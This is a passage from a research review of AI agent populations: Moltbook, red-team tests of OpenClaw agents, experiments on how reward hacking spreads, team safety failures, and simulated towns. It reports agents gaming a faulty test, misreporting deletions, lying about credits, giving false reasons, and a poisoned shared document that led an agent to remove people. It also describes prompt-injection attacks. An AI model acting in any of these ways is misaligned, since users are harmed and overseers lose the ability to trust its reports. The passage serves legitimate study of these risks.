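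Each agent's owner chooses its model, writes its personality, grants it access to tools and can switch it off. Moltbook controls the accounts and the feed, and publishes a file of instructions that also suggests topics. Owners can therefore inspect their own agents' memory, while Moltbook can see all the posts but none of the agents' memory. No one holds both the messages and the agents' transcripts for Moltbook, whereas OpenAI held both in the July incident.

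### Growth, a breach and a sale

Moltbook gained more than 150,000 agents within 72 hours (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*), and by 5 February the site showed more than 1.6 million (Fortune, 2026). Far fewer were active. Lai and colleagues combined three collections of Moltbook data and found 181,585 agents that had posted or commented by 15 June, of which only 30,076 did so regularly and had produced at least ten items. The data have gaps, but registrations probably overstate the number of agents that ever took part by more than ten times. Most of the active agents seem to have arrived early, since *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counts 174,458 in data that end in March.

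Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone on the internet could at first read and change the site's database, which contained 1.5 million agents' keys, 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. An outsider could use an agent's key to post as that agent, so some posts from the first days may come from neither the named agent nor its owner. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* adds that nothing limited how many agents one person could register. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February, replaced every key and fixed the flaw.

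Meta agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March (Bloomberg, *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents*, 2026) and moved the site's team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. Ars Technica's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the AI agent social network* (2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson praising the founders' "always-on directory" for connecting agents. The price is not public. The site is still running, and on 7 June its counter showed 3.3 million posts and 17.9 million comments. *Autoreflection* (2026) found older posts unchanged on the live site in July.

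### Telling agents from people by their timing

Moltbook launched with no check that a poster was an AI. In February it added a puzzle that language models can solve faster than people can, but a person can give the puzzle to a model. Such a check also can't show who decided what to post.

Li, of Tsinghua University, tried to work this out from the timing of posts. The data covered 14 days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li reasoned that an agent woken by a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post at irregular ones. For each of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li calculated the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous (15.3 per cent) and those above 1.0 as human-influenced (54.8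 per cent). The rest fell in between.

The trouble is that a regular heartbeat need not produce regular posts, because the agent may decide not to post. Suppose it posts with probability p each time it wakes. The gaps between posts then average 1/p heartbeats, with a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p).

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats, with no human involved, scores 0.71 and falls in the middle group. It must post at more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous.

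This simple model never gives a score above 1.0, but an interruption can push the score higher. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for 14 days, apart from the 44-hour shutdown, would score about 1.02 and count as human-influenced, unless Li left the shutdown out of the calculation. Shapira and colleagues also found that OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed to run. The test can also make the opposite mistake and classify a person who schedules ready-made posts as autonomous.

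Li found no significant association between timing and either promotional language or the features of owners' X accounts, which left the shutdown as the main check. But Li gives conflicting accounts of what followed it. In one passage, irregular posters returned first and made up 87.7 per cent of the authors active in the first six hours, but in another, heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators did. Since Moltbook had replaced everyone's keys, owners probably had to reconnect their agents either way, so the order of return may mostly show which owners were paying attention. I would not treat 15.3 and 54.8 per cent as estimates of the shares of agents that were autonomous and human-led.

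Li's finding about spam is more reliable because it doesn't depend on this classification. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of the site's total at the time, and posted nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although the comments were varied enough that several people could have been involved. The accounts' share of comments later fell to 0.5 per cent, which Li links to action by the platform.

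Li also traced six headline-making themes to the first post on each. Claims of consciousness, a mock religion called Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with irregular posters. Anti-human manifestos began with an agent in the middle group, and the phrase "my human" appeared in Moltbook's own suggestions. The origin of talk about a secret language was unclear, though The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’* reports that people staged a viral post about it.

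Li emphasises that no theme began with a clearly autonomous agent, but could classify the timing of only four of the six first posters. If 15.3 per cent of agents count as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51).

### Norms, repetition and harmful posts

Lai and colleagues measured how varied the agents' writing was and how this changed. They turned each post or comment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured the distance between texts. The distance is 0 for identical texts and about 0.89 for two unrelated posts by different Reddit users. Texts by the same agent within a single week were 0.49 apart on average, compared with 0.79 for texts by the same Reddit user.

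Agents' variety also fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks, while that of Reddit users did not fall. Among 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65 per cent became more repetitive, though the trend was statistically clear for only 13 per cent. The evidence that agents grew more like one another is weaker. They became slightly more similar on average, but only 45 per cent of them moved in that direction.

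The studies' findings on norms differ. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found that communities resembled one another more than Reddit's do, and that the match between a community's identity and its content weakened over time. Both findings could be true if agents pick up a community's format but ignore its topic. Similar models with similar instructions could also develop the same habits without influencing each other, as may have happened in the July incident.

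The agents rarely conversed in the ordinary sense. Li found that when one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in typical human networks. Attention was also very uneven. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of upvotes.

Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of content. A prompt injection is text that tries to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. The figure counts attempts, and outsiders cannot see how many agents obeyed because the consequences would occur on their owners' machines.

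### Self-organisation, prompting or imitation

Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53. The interviews suggest that owners mostly supplied material, goals and limits, and left individual posts to the agent. About two-thirds of those surveyed changed their agent's setup at least weekly. The 17,000 owners, the staged posts and the spam could support the view that humans direct most of the activity. Gal Nagli of Wiz, quoted in Fortune (2026), called the network "largely humans operating fleets of bots", though a person can operate a fleet without writing what it posts.

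The survey also provides some evidence of self-organisation. Of 50 owners who answered the question, 34 said that other agents' reactions influenced their own agent quite a bit or a great deal. These are owners' impressions, and the survey covered only agents whose writing was more distinctive than average. Agents' own accounts are no more reliable. One agent told the researchers that it could not post replies without its owner's approval, but its owner said that it posted automatically every three hours.

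A third explanation is that agents reproduce the human forums in their training data. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether their posting is social at all or an "as-if performance". Earlier work reviewed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow patterns familiar from human forums. Imitation can't be the full explanation, though, because a faithful copy of Reddit would contain far more back-and-forth.

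All three explanations can be true of one post. An owner may write the agent's personality, a heartbeat may wake the agent, another agent may supply the topic, and the training data may supply the style. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public traces cannot show how far agents' actions are their own. Moltbook also does not record whether owners draft or edit posts.

Owners' records would settle much of this. For a random sample of agents, researchers would need to know what triggered each post (a heartbeat, a scheduled task or a human message), what the human wrote, and what the agent's files contained at the time. Separating imitation from interaction would take an experiment, such as giving some copies of the same agents a live feed and others a fixed archive of human posts. Norms that appeared only among the agents with the live feed would be good evidence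 of self-organisation.

### Agents of Chaos: a small live test

Shapira and colleagues had records of this kind for a much smaller group. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, each on its own virtual machine with email, a chat service, persistent memory and the ability to run commands. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave, and most of them did not own the agents they were testing.

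Humans initiated most of the agents' actions. The agents rarely used heartbeats to pursue a goal on their own, even when their owners told them to act autonomously. This supports the sceptics about Moltbook, although bugs in the scheduling software may explain part of it. One agent, Ash, posted on Moltbook because its owner asked for a summary of the previous day, but Ash wrote the summary itself, so even with full records it is hard to classify the post as simply human or autonomous. Another Moltbook agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password.

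The study describes eleven cases of failure. Many began with an agent obeying someone who was not its owner. One agent, Ash, gave a tester a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when asked for the whole email. A tester using the display name of Ash's owner failed to fool Ash in a channel where the two had already spoken, but succeeded in a new private channel and got Ash to delete its memory and instructions. Agents also misreported their work. Ash said it had deleted a secret when it had only disabled its own access to the mailbox.

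The failure that matters most for populations began with a shared document. A tester persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" and keep a link to it in memory, then added harmful instructions to the document. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the chat server and, without being asked, passed the link to another agent. Testing Ash before the edit would not have revealed the problem.

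Agents could spread caution in the same way. A tester made the same request of two agents, and the one that refused warned the one that complied. They then agreed on a stricter policy. In four further cases the agents resisted attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator commands. Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that these failures can happen, not to measure how often, so the eleven failures and five successes should not be read as a failure rate.

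### Who could identify, remove or warn?

The X handle on a profile is the only public link between a Moltbook agent and its owner. Lai and colleagues found a handle for 97 per cent of the agents in their data. When they checked 1,494 handles in August, 213 belonged to accounts that had been suspended, renamed or deleted. Even a working handle may not reveal the owner's legal name, so it falls well short of an agent ID. In Li's data, 39 per cent of comments had no author name.

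Outsiders can evaluate the population only after the fact and can monitor only part of it. Even after combining three collections, Lai and colleagues had about 58 per cent of the comments Moltbook counted, partly because the site had removed spam and other posts. New limits on data access after 10 February also reduced their coverage.

Moltbook can suspend an account, as it once did with Ash, and an owner can shut an agent down. But a suspended agent keeps running, with its memory, email and tools intact. The site's incentives are also weak. Agents earn "karma" for popular posts, and one owner told Lai and colleagues that he hardly cared what his agent said as long as it earned karma and avoided the spam filter.

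Reporting the database flaw worked because Wiz knew whom to contact and Moltbook could fix it. Reports about agents' conduct spread by chance. Shapira and colleagues learned of the accusation against Ash from acquaintances outside the laboratory. None of these studies describes a way for Moltbook to warn an email provider or another network about a dangerous agent. Such a warning would need an identifier that both services recognise, and a Moltbook username does not identify an account at an email provider.

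## Controlled experiments on how misconduct spreads between agents

The July incident and Moltbook cannot show whether agents pick up bad habits from one another or behave alike because they are similar. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by controlling which agents see misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) did this in 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. Most of the agents that rarely cheated alone cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

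### A test that honest code cannot pass

Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code that recognised particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task was supposed to write ABORT and explain why. An agent could cheat by writing code that checks for the faulty test's input and returns the wrong answer needed to pass.

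Agents in teams could also open a file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. A program marked code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. On these problems, the program therefore tended to accept code that cheated and reject honest code.

Before each experiment, Vaid recorded the design, the sample size and a predicted range for the result, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. A detection program flagged suspicious code, and AI reviewers with no information about what each agent had seen then checked the flagged code.

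Of the agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 7 per cent cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty and they could not have learned to cheat from teammates. The team instructions included a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. Simply comparing lone agents with teams would therefore have wrongly attributed the effect of that sentence to being in a team.

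### Separating contagion from similarity

Once the live teams had submitted some work, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Some of this gap may exist because teammates worked on the same problem, and some problems are easier to cheat on than others. When a problem is easy to cheat on, a teammate is more likely to have cheated already, and the agent reading the file is more likely to cheat whatever it sees.

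In a trial with people, random assignment deals with this difficulty. If a coin toss decides who sees the bad example, the two groups differ on average only in what they have seen. An experimenter with AI agents can match the groups even more closely, by giving fresh copies of one model the same problems in every group and changing a single feature of the file. Vaid did this with planted files, most of them containing a real cheat from an earlier run. Let p₁ be the share of agents that cheat with the example in view and p₀ the share that cheat without it. The effect of the example is then

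p₁ − p₀,

because whatever the copies have in common affects both shares.

Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Luna's cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent. This 52-point increase is much smaller than the 90-point gap in the live teams, as one would expect if similarity had widened that gap, though the experiments also differed in other ways. The same exposure raised cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Vaid also showed agents two and three accepted cheats, much as an evaluator would to find Granovetter's thresholds, and found that most of the increase came from the first.

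Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, often copied cheats from teammates, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 hardly ever did. That study used different kinds of cheat, and its bad examples came from models that had learned to cheat in training. Cheating therefore spread between agents in two quite different set-ups, but the ranking of models did not carry over, so developers need to test each new model themselves. The second study also matters because Vaid holds equity in a start-up that simulates companies using many agents.

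### Labels, warnings and new tasks

Vaid used further comparisons to find out what encourages copying and what discourages it. The figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What Vaid changed | Cheated without the change | Cheated with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Added a line to the file reversing the acceptance after an audit | 96% | 68% |
| Added an honest agent's note to the file | 96% | 93% |
| Added an honest agent's warning to the team chat, with the cheat unlabelled | 64% | 21% |
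| Showed six honest teammates whose code had failed | 0% | 14% |
| Showed an accepted cheat on an earlier problem in the same conversation | 32% | 70% |
| Did the same, but gave the new problem to a fresh agent with only the first agent's notes | 32% | 39% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading. In one experiment an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat (34 per cent) cheated themselves. That is far below the rate after a cheat was accepted, but about five times the rate for agents working alone. One likely reason is that a rejected entry still contains code that beats the test. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared file might work better than labelling them, but Vaid leaves this to future research.

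Agents also seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission to copy, and some gave it as their reason. Agents' stated reasons can be misleading, but the label experiments support this one, because changing only the label changed how many agents copied the same code. Permission cannot be the whole explanation, since many agents copied cheats that they could see had failed review.

Warnings worked best when they appeared in the chat before the program had accepted the cheat. After a chat warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabelled, but 82 per cent did if the program had already accepted it. In another experiment with unlabelled cheats, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one and 2 with two. A reporting channel for agents should therefore reach the rest of the team before an automatic checker approves the work. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues,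 2026) reports that warnings worked even better against a different problem, the spread of ideas that urge agents to pass them on. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune. The operator gave that warning before work began, whereas the warnings in Vaid's study came from a peer.

The last two rows of the table show that the habit carried over strongly to a new problem within one conversation but barely persisted when a fresh agent took over. Nobody retrained the models during the experiments, so the habit must have depended on the text in the agent's context. Operators could probably weaken it by starting each task with a fresh agent. That would be harder with agents like those on Moltbook, which keep long-term notes and rewrite their own instructions.

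### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 others always submitted honest code, which left 191 live agents. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

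This is weaker evidence of contagion than the planted files. Vaid chose where to put the first cheater but not which agents would later have cheating neighbours. Two neighbouring agents may both have copied a third, and seeing honest agents fail also encourages some cheating. The timing does favour contagion, because agents could see only code from the previous round.

None of the 3,055 submissions for a second problem involved cheating. They made up a third of all submissions in this experiment, which implies that four of the 12 networks worked on that problem. The evidence that cheating spreads therefore comes from eight networks working on a single programming problem. In half of those eight, honest agents posted warnings, and cheating reached only 12 per cent. Cheating can evidently spread through a large group or fail to spread, and Vaid's results do not show how to predict which will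 happen.

### How many subjects are 20,000 agents?

The total of 20,111 counts agents again in every round, so it represents about 12,400 distinct agents. GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 16,129 of the 20,111, and five of the six models come from OpenAI.

Asking one person the same question 84 times does not reveal what 84 people think. Copies of a model are a little more varied than that, because models choose with some randomness, but they are far from independent. Statisticians estimate how much information such a sample contains with the formula

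effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of agents, m the number in each cluster, and ρ the correlation between members of a cluster. Most of Vaid's experiments had 84 agents in each group, made up of 14 problems with six copies on each. If copies working on the same problem always did the same thing, ρ would be 1 and the 84 agents would be worth only 14. If ρ were 0.5, they would be worth 24.

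Vaid's analysis accounts for differences between problems, and the main effects are large enough to remain after this correction. But the experiments used only a small number of models, and running more copies of the same model doesn't make up for that. The results are therefore precise for GPT-5.6 Luna but much less so for AI agents in general.

Agents that interact are even less independent. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) reports counts of agents only as descriptive figures because its agents negotiate with each other. By the same reasoning, one of Vaid's networks is closer to a single observation than to 191 separate ones. Vaid could therefore say little about how a network's shape affects cheating. Cheating reached 34 per cent in randomly connected networks and 26 per cent in networks where an agent's neighbours were also connected to each other, but with so few networks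 the difference could be chance.

Similarity between agents can also change what a group achieves. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents had to divide their requests between two resources. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each agent saw a different one. The share of requests for the first resource barely changed (158 of 216 with different numbers and 160 with a shared number), but the variety within groups allowed nine of the 24 groups with different numbers to complete all their jobs. An evaluator who looked only at the average agent would have seen almost no difference.

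### Harm without a bad example

Groups can also do harm when there is no misconduct to copy. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager divided up the work, and the coders could not message one another.

In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. If the software treats x of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

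(4,000x + 500(100 − x)) / 100 = 500 + 35x.

The budget therefore allows for 14 treatments, but 28 of the patients had sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

Teams sacrificed the patients more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but no more than about 5 for two less capable models. On a second task, building a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so a good result on one task is poor evidence about another. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported a gap between teams and single agents on the same two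 tasks and in consultancy proposals. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams also gave the teams' proposals lower marks for ethics.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. To measure it, they had an AI model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished system, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams. Once the analysis took these three behaviours into account, the difference fell to 3.9 points, so they account for about 84 per cent of it:

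(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 0.84.

This explanation is less certain than the gap, because the experimenters chose whether agents worked in teams but not whether they ran tests or fixed faults. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Still, the pattern resembles the July incident, in which some agents decided that alerting a human was not their task.

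Review by other coders, dedicated reviewers or the manager did not consistently close the gap between teams and single agents, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with two of the more capable models. The most dependable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams up to the standard of single agents on the sepsis task, and came close on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6.

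Teams with a safety lead caught more sepsis because they were willing to spend more, so the conflict between the goals remained. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one, and they tested only Claude models. A safety lead also needs authority over everyone's work, which is easy to grant inside one company but not among agents with different owners.

### One agent each or one agent for everyone

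*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closer to testing a multi-principal population. In its 77 scenarios, several users share a scarce resource: a computing budget, a queue for releasing software, a clinic's calendar or a group booking. Either each user has a separate agent, or one coordinator serves them all. Separate agents produced worse results for the group than a coordinator did in all four settings, even when they could exchange messages. With the shared computing budget, teams of agents running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result when they could communicate and 7 per cent when they could not, compared with 64 per cent for a coordinator.

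Larger teams were more passive. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever took action fell from 82 per cent in teams of four to 25 per cent in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an evaluator who looked only at total output would prefer the agents that interfered.

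The coordinator has two advantages: it sees every request and can act for everyone. The clinic scenarios partly separate the effects of these advantages. When the facts about an urgent patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6 Sol teams succeeded in 57 per cent of cases and the coordinator in 93 per cent. When all the facts arrived in one call, the teams succeeded in 93 per cent and the coordinator in 97 per cent, so missing information explained most of the gap for that model. For Opus 5, the gap between teams and the coordinator stayed at about 12 points, and the agents often had the facts but still booked the patient too late.

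Which remedies worked also depended on the setting. Adding a lead agent helped teams of every size with the computing budget. In group bookings, allowing only a lead agent to check out worked no better than rerunning the failed cases. The problem there was timing. Agents almost always sent the crucial request to the agent placing the order, but that agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 per cent of runs. When the booking system blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent on a plain rerun. Such a rule is especially promising for populations with many owners, because the platform can apply it to every agent without controlling any of them.

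### Bias that emerges through interaction

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the naming experiment that produced the group preferences Baronchelli later described. Before interacting with others, Llama 3.1 agents choosing between the letters Q and M chose M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials. That is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, but groups of 24 such agents favoured M.

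The bias came from how agents responded to experience. Agents that had played M while their partner played Q, then Q while their next partner played M, chose M on their third turn 85 per cent of the time. When the letters were swapped, agents chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. By the third meeting, the average chance of choosing M had risen to 56 per cent, and agents that succeeded with M then kept using it.

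So the bias is absent only from agents with no history, and an evaluator could find it by testing one agent with many different histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues did essentially this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). They recorded how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used those probabilities to simulate groups. The simulations closely matched groups of real agents, which is good evidence that tests of individual agents can predict a group's behaviour if they include the influence of others. But testing every history was feasible because the game is tiny. Each meeting has four possible outcomes, so a full memory of five meetings allows only 4⁵ = 1,024 histories, whereas a coding agent has too many possible histories to list.

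The simulations also show that small test groups can behave differently from larger ones. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63 to 100 per cent as the groups grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) likewise suggests that larger groups of up to 500 agents are at least as prone as groups of 50 to adopt a bad position held by the majority.

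Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily outsiders could overturn a name that a population had already settled on. They added agents that always used the alternative, and found that the share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. Defenders can't tell how many hostile agents a population could withstand unless they know where it falls in that range.

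### What short experiments leave out

Developers can already run tests like these, since Vaid used a published benchmark and mostly models available to anyone through a commercial service. That counts against the testing claim taken literally, but the experiments still differ from real populations in several ways.

The experiments had no real stakes (no patient depended on the sepsis software, for example), and the experimenters built the conflicts into the tasks. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, similarly object that the experimenters in the naming game told agents what to value by awarding points for matching. The game shows that agents can sustain a convention when someone rewards it, but not which conventions they would form without a reward. Vaid's impossible tests are less artificial than they may seem, since hopeless tasks also dominated the message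 board in July.

The experiments only simulated mixed ownership. In those by Paliskara and colleagues, agents served different users, but one research team ran them all and could read every log. The same was true in the experiments by Taraz and colleagues, where agents assigned work on behalf of four employees. Two of the employees had privately said they wanted to avoid a certain colleague. Of 135 agents that tried to honour this wish, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, though nobody had told them to deceive. Divided loyalties can evidently lead agents to misbehave even without a bad example to copy. But all the agents in a run used the same model, and no outside owner could bring in a hostile agent or change one halfway through.

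Agents may also recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Agents that recognise a test could behave better because someone is watching, or worse because they think the consequences are unreal. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of AI models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, but *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing such suspicions made covert misbehaviour more common.

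Vaid's comparisons are partly protected against this problem. Agents took the same test whether or not they saw a cheat, so suspicion should affect both groups unless the planted cheat makes the test look more or less real. The differences between groups are therefore a better guide to deployment than the raw rates. In a population, one agent could also tell the others that they are in a test, and an experimenter could measure the effect by planting that message just as they plant a cheat.

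The lack of long experiments is the hardest gap to close, partly because of the expense. Running 74 of the *Worse Together* scenarios once each with a team of Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens. Vaid's networks ran for only five rounds, and cheating on the first problem was still rising in the last round. If the agents had kept working, cheating might have levelled off, died out or become normal practice.

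## Emergence World and the AI Village: watching agents over weeks

Two projects have watched groups of agents for far longer than the five rounds of Vaid's networks. Emergence World ran five different line-ups of ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days each. The AI Village has given agents real computers and internet access every weekday since April 2025. Both have found behaviour that a short test would probably miss, though it is less clear how much of it is drift.

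### How to measure drift

An agent that behaves badly on day 10 may have drifted, or it may have met a situation that it would have handled just as badly on day 1. To tell which, an evaluator has to put the earlier and later versions of the agent in the same situation.

One way is to save the agent's memory at the start and again on day t, load each version into fresh copies of the model, and give every copy the same test situations. If p(0) is the share of copies that misbehave with the starting memory, and p(t) the share that misbehave with the memory from day t, then

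drift = p(t) − p(0).

If both groups run at the same time, any update to the model affects both. To measure drift caused by an update, the evaluator would hold the memory fixed and change the model instead. For a population, the evaluator would need to save and restart the whole group, because an agent's behaviour may depend on which other agents are present.

A test lasting minutes can't detect drift through memory, because the memory hardly changes in that time. After every 40 actions, the AI Village's software prompts an agent to write down what it wants to remember (Binksmith, *How the AI Village works*). The agent then starts a new session with its updated notes, and shortens them when they grow too long. A test of 30 actions would end before the first note. Suppose each rewrite has a 1 per cent chance of dropping a caveat such as "I have not checked this". The caveat would then have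 only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 rewrites (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Repeating the short test thousands of times would reveal rare behaviour but not this loss, because every run would start with a fresh memory.

Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a worse possibility, in which an AI that behaves well at deployment becomes a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. This is an argument about future systems rather than a finding, but tests before deployment would miss such a change for the same reason.

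### The simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town with more than 40 locations, New York's weather, live news and internet access for research. All five versions of the town began with the same ten characters, whose roles included risk researcher, conflict mediator and community anchor. Four versions each used a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini agents, three Gemini agents and three Grok agents.

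The agents keep a record of events, a diary and a list of their relationships. They have more than 120 tools, many of which work only in certain places. For example, the software blocks agents from voting anywhere but the town hall.

An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three and can earn more in a regular contest, where agents present their recent achievements and vote on who deserves a grant.

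Agents can propose new laws, new tools, new residents or the removal of an existing resident. A proposal needs 70 per cent support, so in a full town the proposer needs six others to support it. For a new tool, the agents must also write the code and submit it to an AI reviewer. An AI administrator then makes the tool available to everyone. Across all five worlds, this process produced two tools, which agents used nine times in total.

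The rules were the same in every world, but they were not entirely clear. Akkil and colleagues list prohibitions on theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but their published prompts and constitution ban only the first three. Some of these bans appear next to an incentive to break them. Agents need "influence", and their instructions list punching as a way to get it before adding that physical violence is criminal. The intelligence specialist's role includes the advice "Take what you can". The worlds therefore tested how models handle conflicting instructions as well as whether they obey rules.

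### What happened in the five worlds

Akkil and colleagues score each world on eleven indicators. The table shows the main ones. Its crime counts come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the summary published by Emergence AI, which built the platform.

| Indicator | Claude | Gemini | Grok | GPT-5-mini | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end, out of 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Successful punches, thefts and arsons | 0 | 683 | 183 | 2 | 352 |
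| Lies confirmed against the world's records | 18 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Articles added to the constitution | 32 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Blog and noticeboard posts | 249 | 281 | 18 | 12 | 360 |
| Standard tools used by at least three agents | 73% | 77% | 56% | 21% | 82% |
| Inequality of credits (Gini coefficient, where 0 is equal) | 0.48 | 0.51 | – | – | 0.59 |

The Claude agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85 per cent a healthy range and call anything higher rubber-stamping. The Claude world had no crime but had more confirmed lies than any other world. In a typical lie, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, when the credit ledger showed that it had some.

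All ten Gemini agents survived despite constant crime, and they built elaborate shared stories with no basis in the world's records. The Grok agents were punching and robbing one another within hours, and all of them died within about four days. Agents could die only by running out of energy or by a vote, so the punches did not kill them directly, but theft took credits that victims needed to recharge.

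The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes, but Emergence AI reports that they failed to do what they needed to survive, and all ten died within seven days. They made only two proposals and cast no votes, according to Gizmodo. Counting only crimes would have made this world look almost perfectly safe.

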